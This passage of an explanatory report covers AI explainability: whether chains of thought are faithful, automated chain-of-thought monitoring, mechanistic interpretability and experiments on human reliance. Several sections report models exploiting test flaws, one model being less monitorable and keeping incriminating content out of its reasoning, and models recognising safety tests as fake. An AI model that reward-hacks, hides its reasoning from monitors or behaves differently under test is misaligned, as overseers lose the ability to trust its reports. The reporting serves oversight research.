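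In a hospital, the hint might be a junior doctor's note in the record saying "probably pneumonia". A model could take its diagnosis from the note but write a chain of thought that leads from the cough and fever to pneumonia. A consultant might then mistake the diagnosis for an independent second opinion. Suppose the note determines the diagnosis in 100 of 200 cases, and the chain of thought mentions the note in 25 of those 100 and in none of the others. That leaves 175 cases with no mention of the note, and the note determined the diagnosis in 75 (43%) of them. So a consultant who finds no mention of the note should lower her estimate of the probability that it determined the diagnosis only slightly, from 50% to 43%.

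### The case against treating a chain of thought as an explanation

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. They collect evidence of failures to meet each condition. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm and later use the correct length, 13 cm, without noting the correction. It may still give 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. A chain of thought can also omit a cause. In one study, researchers arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern.

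Barez and colleagues think the way models compute may explain much of this. A language model does many computations in parallel, whereas text presents steps one after another. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the computation resembled looking up the sum of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Parallel computation could also explain the square root example, since the model can reach 12 by another route when one step is missing.

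Researchers often overlook these problems. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

The hint experiments may make chains of thought look less faithful than they are. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the experiments confuse incomplete accounts with unfaithful ones, since any short text about a large parallel computation has to leave something out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention hints much more often when given more computation. We would expect some increase if the extra computation allows several attempts. If a model had a 25% chance of mentioning a hint on each independent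 attempt, it would mention the hint at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. More attempts would not help with a hint that the model never mentions.

The distinction between an unfaithful chain of thought and an incomplete one is fair, but it matters less to someone trying to predict failures. If the consultant does not know that the model relied on the note, it makes little difference to her whether the chain of thought was false or just left the note out.

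A chain of thought can also be useful without being faithful. If a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, a reader can check that the third side is 13 cm and the total 30 cm, however the model got there. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this benefit and would keep chains of thought for communication. But the benefit depends on the reader being able to check every step, and checking one answer doesn't predict when later answers will be wrong.

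### Monitoring as a more modest use

Also in July, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains of thought are worth reading even though they are incomplete. (The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked on both papers.) Korbak and colleagues proposed automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, so that people or software can block the action or investigate it. When models exploited a flaw in a test, their reasoning often revealed it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor is useful even if it catches only some misbehaviour, but an explanation that leaves out the main cause may mislead its reader.

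The design of language models also gives a reason to expect some reasoning to appear in the text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers, and information can move only from earlier layers to later ones. To carry a calculation further than the layers allow, the model has to write something down and read it back. If the layers could carry out three successive steps, for example, a twelve-step calculation would take at least four passes, and the first three would have to leave their results in the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text because models learn from human writing. When a task needs less reasoning, a model may still write its reasoning out, but it doesn't have to.

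If this argument is right, a chain of thought might reveal some medical errors but not others. If a model calculates a child's dose from body weight and misplaces the decimal point, the mistake may well appear in its working. But inventing a dose of bisoprolol for a patient whose record gives none requires hardly any reasoning, so the chain of thought may contain no trace of the error.

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose even this limited view. Rewarding chains of thought for looking acceptable may make them less faithful to how the model reaches its decisions, and new designs might let models do long calculations without writing out their reasoning. If chains of thought were public, users could report problems, but a developer worried about its reputation might then train the model to produce reasoning that looks safe. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation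 on whether to publish them. This complicates the idea that disclosure builds trust, because publishing the reasoning might make it less informative.

### GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability

Researchers have begun to measure how useful chains of thought are to a monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate their legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (roughly, whether the reasoning includes what is needed to reach the answer). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that monitoring has proven effective at detecting misbehaviour but may be fragile.

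OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's safety documentation, quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that some of the researchers who warned in 2025 that monitoring was fragile were from OpenAI, including Jakub Pachocki, now its chief scientist.

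OpenAI notes that the evidence that Astra can escape monitoring comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to try, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. But the decrease in monitorability also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the documentation quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that do not depend on the chain of thought.

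Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies, which might follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

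These evaluations mostly concern misbehaviour, so they do not show whether Astra's chains of thought have become a worse guide to ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose. But they show that chains of thought can become less informative while the model improves in other respects. A bank that relied on reading chains of thought would therefore have to test after each update whether they still revealed the problems it was looking for.

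### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability examines a model's internal computations instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. A language model contains many artificial neurons, each of which produces a number for every token the model processes. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model much harder to understand than if each neuron stood for one concept. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. With only two neurons, A and B, it could represent "aspirin" by activity in A, "Tuesday" by activity in B, and "Paris" by equal activity in both. Neuron A would then respond to both aspirin and Paris, so someone watching only A could not tell which the text was about.

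Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to one concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network that uses 30 million features to approximate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Only a few of these features are active at a time. The researchers labelled a feature by reading the texts that activated it most strongly. For example, they gave the label "Texas" to a feature that responded to passages about Texas.

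A circuit is a group of features that affect one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced how the "Dallas" features activated the "Texas" features, which combined with the "capital" features to favour "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model wrote "Sacramento". This swap should not have produced California's capital if the model had simply memorised the sentence about Dallas.

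### How familiarity can lead to hallucination

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents an answer. The statistical account of hallucination explains why a model that only imitates text will guess. Developers then train the model to decline when it lacks an answer, and Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that does this. They describe roughly the following process:

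1. Any question put to the model as an assistant activates "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the tendency to decline.
3. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress the features that favour declining.
4. Other features, such as those for sports, then determine what the model answers.

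When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a record of him. It answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan because the familiar name had switched off its tendency to decline.

The process goes wrong when the model has learned a name but not the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model declined to answer.

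Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the activity of particular features:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activated "known answer" features | Named a seemingly random sport |
| Jordan's sport | Suppressed "known answer" features | Sometimes gave a word suggesting uncertainty |
| Jordan's sport | Activated "unknown name" features | Did not decline |
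| A paper by Batson | Activated "known answer" features | Invented an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Suppressed "known answer" features | Eventually declined |

Four of these five results support the account. They are more convincing than the results of Basu and colleagues' attempt to correct missed emergencies, which worked no better than switching off random concepts. Here, activating the features led to invented answers and suppressing them led to caution, and random disruption would be unlikely to produce opposite effects in the expected directions. But the "unknown name" features did not have the expected effect, and the researchers generally had to change features far beyond their normal levels to see interesting results. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

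The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even in these, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The second network only approximates the original, and the method does not explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. For these reasons, they would treat finding no problem as only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

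The account nevertheless suggests a test that a hospital could run. A familiar drug name, such as bisoprolol, might have the same effect as Karpathy's name and suppress the model's tendency to decline, even when the record gives no dose. If so, the model should invent missing doses more often for common drugs than for rare ones. The hospital could check this without access to the model's internals by deleting the doses of 200 common drugs and 200 rare ones from copies of its records and comparing the drafts. Lindsey and colleagues studied people's names in a model released in 2024, so the result might well be different. If the prediction held, doctors would know to be particularly careful with the drugs they prescribe most often.

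### Checking a chain of thought against the model's internals

Lindsey and colleagues also compared what the model wrote about its reasoning with its internal activity. In one problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine directly. When the user said that the answer was probably 4, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Its internal activity confirmed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to match. But when the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it did use the square root of 64, as it claimed, and suggesting a wrong answer did not change the result.

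This goes further than the hint experiments, which show that a hint affected the answer but not how. It could eventually help auditors find reasoning that a model does not write down. However, the researchers chose problems where they already had a good idea of what to look for, and they could not explain why the model relied on the user's suggestion. Someone auditing a bank's chatbot would rarely know in advance which of its answers had a hidden cause.

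### Reading concepts that a model does not write

Research published in July 2026 offers a quicker view of unwritten reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to write, either immediately or later. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer, the lens uses

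*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h*

*J* measures how a small change at that layer would alter the model's final state at the current token or a later one, averaged over 1,000 texts. Multiplying the model's current activity by *J* and converting the result into a score for each token gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, rather than those that happen to affect one particular sentence.

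In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the text. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

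The results also help explain why models describe themselves poorly. Gurnee and colleagues divided the internal representation of each concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Yet replacing it with another concept's readable part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was replaced instead. A model's reports therefore seem to draw on a small share of its internal activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with people, who can describe a plan they have made but not how their brain adjusts their posture.

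Most of the paper's examples of auditing concern misbehaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. Suppressing these concepts sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. A regulator would want to know this, because good test results mean less if they depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

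If the lens reliably shows something like "unknown" or "guess" when a model invents a dose, hospital software could warn the doctor even when every draft gives the same wrong dose, an error that comparing drafts cannot detect. But the lens works mainly for concepts that correspond to a single token, and a drug's name may take several. Its output is also mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens an approximate and incomplete tool.

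### The missing evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies reports using an internal explanation to predict or repair a failure in a deployed medical, financial or military system. Lindsey and colleagues come closest, with a medical question they wrote themselves. It described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain below the right ribs and a headache, and asked the model to choose one more symptom to ask about. The model chose disturbed vision, which is a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which would point to a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

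The example shows that researchers can sometimes trace how a model reached a medical suggestion, but the suggestion was sensible, so there was no failure to explain. In another medical example, the same researchers could not tell whether the model was really distinguishing between two heart conditions. They warn against using such tools to justify trusting medical answers without human experts. A survey by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), *Explainability of Large Language Models*, also says that language model interpretability is at an early stage.

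Time and access are obstacles too. Lindsey and colleagues found that, when the method works, a trained person can usually understand the overall picture for one prompt within one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. At that rate, analysing even one prompt for each of 2,000 discharge letters would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours. The Jacobian lens is faster to read, and outsiders can try it on models whose weights are public. For a closed model such as Claude, a hospital would need the supplier's help, and the supplier would need the hospital's records. The US Department of Defense and Anthropic had the same difficulty.

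An internal explanation would also have to improve on simpler warnings. In the hospital example, checking the letters written without a medication list caught most of the invented doses. To be worth paying for, an internal warning would have to find most of the other 18 among the remaining 1,800 letters without flagging hundreds of correct ones. A supplier could demonstrate this by marking the suspect letters in a new batch before a pharmacist checked them all.

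## Whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly

An accurate account of why a model fails helps little if people keep accepting its wrong outputs. The third premise of the argument for explanation is that people can use that account to decide when to rely on the model. Most experiments test a slightly different claim, that people make better decisions when the system explains each answer. Their results are mixed, but the differences between them suggest what makes an explanation useful.

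### Two measures of correct reliance

A test of whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly has to measure both how often people accept a model's correct outputs and how often they reject its wrong ones. A low acceptance rate for correct outputs means underreliance, and a low rejection rate for wrong outputs means overreliance. Either rate is easy to raise alone, since a person who accepts every output accepts all the correct ones but rejects none of the wrong ones.

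Suppose a model drafts 100 replies to a bank's customers, 80 of them right, and a clerk who cannot tell right drafts from wrong ones accepts 70% of them. On average, he sends 56 right drafts and 14 wrong ones, and rewrites the rest. The bank then adds a fluent explanation to every draft, and he accepts 90%, which on average means 72 right drafts and 18 wrong ones. A survey would find that he trusts the model more, but he still accepts wrong drafts as readily as right ones. He rewrites 20 fewer drafts and sends 4 more wrong replies, so the bank benefits only if a wrong reply costs it less than five rewrites. If the explanations had helped him tell right drafts from wrong ones, he might accept 90% of the right drafts and only 30% of the wrong ones.

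Explanations do not raise trust much. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results differed between studies by more than chance would explain, and the reported spread suggests that the true correlation in a particular setting could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the analysis mainly covers non-generative AI.

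A correlation between explainability and trust also doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust. An explanation that rightly led people to distrust a bad model would count against explainability in this analysis.

People can become more confident after seeing an explanation without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. The students first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed little after they saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.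 With so few students, the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

Explanations did much better in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, who gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. They randomly divided the students into four groups of 20. Three of the groups received something in addition to the answer.

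| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct a wrong answer, a student had to reject it and also choose the right one, which is harder than just rejecting it.

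The model's explanations improved both measures, so they did more than persuade students to accept its answers. Because six in ten answers were right, a group's accuracy is 0.6 times the share of right answers it accepted plus 0.4 times the share of wrong answers it corrected. The model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over the answer alone, with about 16 points from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Students who saw only the answer would have scored higher, at 60%, if they had accepted every answer. Only the group with the model's explanations scored above 60%.

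Even so, that group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. The improvement in corrections, from 22 out of 80 to 38, is also less certain than the improvement in accuracy. All the corrections were to the same four wrong answers, and a different four might have come with more convincing explanations. The paper gives identical test statistics for corrections and accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them. No group worked without AI, so the experiment does not show how well the students would have done alone.

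An earlier experiment with similar questions had a less favourable result. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that work. The results may differ because ChatGPT-5 writes more useful explanations than those available in the earlier experiment.

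Its success did not carry over to visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues gave ten of these to 100 other students. For those who had AI help, the AI again gave six right answers and four wrong ones. Students who also saw a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Those who saw a different model's probabilities accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. These differences could be due to chance, and nothing the researchers added to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy.

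Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit questions about arguments better than questions about shapes. A student can compare each step of an explanation with the LSAT passage, but has to translate a sentence about rotating triangles back into the picture. This is only one possible reason, because the two experiments also differed in their models and in the probabilities those models gave. In the puzzles, the probabilities were often spread over several options, which showed students that the answer was uncertain, whereas ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong LSAT answer.

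### Verdicts, uncertainty and evidence

An explanation could also tell people why the model is unsure. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) tested this with 208 people, who each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a small language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers randomly assigned them to see an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty (for example, that two sources disagreed), or no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

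| Explanation | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The last column measures how well people told correct verdicts from wrong ones. It hardly varies between the groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants still rated the explanations of the verdict as more useful than no explanation, so asking them whether an explanation helped would have given a misleading result.

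Fewer participants opened all the documents when they had an explanation (55% to 57%, compared with 83% without one). The explanations may therefore have saved some reading without greatly reducing accuracy. But people who trusted the system more tended to use the documents less, which is a concern because they are the most likely to miss its errors.

Warren and colleagues emphasise the value of evidence, which participants reported using in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. This shows that people want evidence, but the experiment cannot show how much it improved their decisions, because every group received it. Participants also lost nothing by asking for more research, so a journalist with a deadline might accept more of the wrong verdicts than they did.

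### Doctors given wrong advice

In one study, wrong AI advice made even very experienced radiologists less accurate, though it affected them less than inexperienced ones. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), which is reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

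The drop between these figures includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. Sánchez also notes that the researchers only simulated the AI, made it wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and asked for ratings that affected no patient. He cites another experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. If that is typical, part of the problem is how people respond to advice from any source, and explaining how AI works would not solve that part.

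Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. The AMIE trial in cardiology could not measure this because it added no deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that did add them. The researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained serious errors. After adjustment, these doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, or about 28 points lower on each case with an error if their scores on the other three did not suffer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

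All of these doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. This general knowledge did not prevent the harm. Sánchez points out that it may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so there was no way to measure this.

An explanation of each diagnosis might protect doctors better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. Some had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than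 those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

Some of this advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which the versions of the advice were all correct or all wrong, although this check also removed cases in which the advice mattered more.

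Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the plain ones. With a ranked list, they followed the first diagnosis 80.0% of the time. The comparison is rough because the wrong cases differed between groups, but it suggests that the reasoning helped radiologists accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. Similarly, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but that biased output greatly reduced this benefit and adding a chain of thought did not restore it.

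### Warnings about known failure modes

Each of these explanations concerns a single answer. If a model invents a dose of 5 mg, an explanation that 5 mg is a usual dose for heart failure could make the invented dose more believable. A warning that the model tends to invent doses when the record has no medication list would instead give the doctor a reason to check.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a classification by Hoffman that distinguishes between explanations of a system's reasoning, examples of its failures and diagnoses of why it fails. Hoffman examined 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021 and found that most offered only the shallower kinds.

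The trial closest to a warning of this sort for doctors is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The researchers gave 72 doctors trained in AI six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light and an accuracy score averaged from three other language models. Doctors with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

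A red light marks where a doctor should look without explaining what is wrong. The trial therefore shows that people can use information about reliability even when nobody explains the failure, though it does not show which of the two warnings helped. Such a light would miss an error if the other three models all made the same mistake.

Two earlier experiments tested descriptions of where a system fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people how well an AI system performed on particular kinds of case. The 225 participants looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the system's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was strong. This is consistent with the argument for explaining failure, although the systems classified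 items and did not generate text.

Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to find and describe groups of cases where people relied on AI too much or too little. People then studied these descriptions in a short training session. The training raised accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in blurry images, but it was less effective when they answered questions with ChatGPT's help. The researchers thought this might be because ChatGPT's explanations already gave people some idea of when to trust it.

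Warnings might also make people careless about errors the warning does not cover. In the hypothetical hospital, the 200 letters written without a medication list contained 60 invented doses, and the other 1,800 contained 18. Doctors who checked 40% of all letters at random would catch about 31 errors. If a warning led them to check all 200 risky letters and only 10% of the rest, they would catch about 62 with fewer than half as many checks. But they would catch only about 2 of the 18 errors in the other letters, compared with about 7 under random checking. A trial of such warnings should therefore include errors that the warning does not cover. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which is another reason to measure the effect of a short briefing before relying on it.

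### Trust after a visible mistake

People who follow advice without realising it is wrong may abandon a good system once they see it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people could base forecasts, such as how well business students would do, on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

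People in this experiment and the one with radiologists learned different things about the system, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true outcomes, so they could see every error. Dratsch and colleagues first gave radiologists correct suggestions to build up the system's credibility. Much of a doctor's work is closer to the radiologists' situation, because weeks may pass before anyone discovers a wrong diagnosis. Staff at the same hospital could therefore trust one tool too much because nobody has noticed its errors, and another too little because it once made an obvious one.

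*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) tested whether explaining an automated system's mistakes restores trust in it. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might make mistakes. The researchers explained that the shading from a tree, for example, can resemble a human form. Students given this explanation trusted the detector more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

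That is strong evidence that explaining failure can increase trust, but also a reason not to treat that increase as success. The explanation made the errors seem understandable, but it may not have helped anyone tell a soldier from a shadow in a particular photograph. A supplier could use such an explanation to keep a dissatisfied customer, regardless of the quality of its product.

In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Explanations worked about as well as apologies and promises, and denials worked worst. People may respond differently to a language model, but they could reasonably lose patience with one that explained the same error for the third time.

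Some control over the output may help more than an explanation. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Doctors already have this control when they can edit a draft letter, but patients have none if the hospital sends the letter automatically.

### The cost of checking

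Explanations seem to help most when they make the AI's answer easier to check, which may account for some of the variation in results. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. This suggests that people often accept wrong answers because checking them does not seem worth the effort.

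An explanation can make people either more or less likely to check a model's answers. Suppose a bank employee thinks that 5% of the answers are wrong and that each error would take 40 minutes to put right. She would then expect a check to save her 2 minutes on average. If a check takes 10 minutes, she will sensibly skip it, but if the answer comes with a link to the relevant line of the price list and the check takes 1 minute, she will make it. If the explanation also convinces her that only 2% of the answers are wrong, the expected saving falls to 0.8 minutes, and she skips even the 1-minute check. An explanation therefore encourages checking only if it makes a check take less time than she expects the check to save.

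This fits most of the experiments. Students could compare the steps in the LSAT explanations with the passage, but the explanations of the visual puzzles were harder to compare with the pictures. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the documents were in the same window as the verdict, and almost everyone opened at least one. They cite an earlier experiment in which people had to follow links to outside sources and did so only 22% to 28% of the time. Sánchez suggests a similar reason why AI helps doctors find cancers in screening images but has not clearly improved their reasoning about whole cases. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He says nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also report that people defer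 to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently prevent this.

Making AI output easy to check is not enough if users lack the knowledge to judge what they find. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the Oxford study, users of medical chatbots saw the right condition on the screen and still could not pick it out. Giving such users reasons for each condition would probably make all the conditions sound plausible.

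The check also has to use a source other than the model's own explanation, such as a link to the patient's record. Otherwise a doctor may read in seconds the model's explanation that an invented dose is standard for the illness, and become more confident in the error.

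## Transparency for oversight against commercial performance

Experiments with warnings suggest that people can use accurate information about where a model fails, at least on some tasks. A hospital can measure some failures itself, but only the supplier knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and what other customers have reported. The fourth premise of the argument for explanation is that those who hold such information will disclose it. Doubters often describe a trade-off between transparency and performance, a phrase that covers several different risks to the supplier: a less accurate model, a more expensive one, fewer secrets, or more lawsuits and fewer customers.

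### Accuracy

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let a bank use an opaque model if it clearly outperformed a simpler one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that opaque models often don't clearly outperform simpler ones when the data are structured, as in a table with meaningful columns such as age or income. She calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

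Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. The program CORELS produced a model with three rules. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. The shorter model also reduces the risk of clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

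CORELS keeps its models short by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy one would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01, three rules misclassify 34% of cases and ten rules misclassify 32%. The totals are 0.37 and 0.42, so the program prefers the three rules. An organisation can therefore decide beforehand how much accuracy it would trade for simplicity, and Rudin has found that the price is often close to zero. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data.

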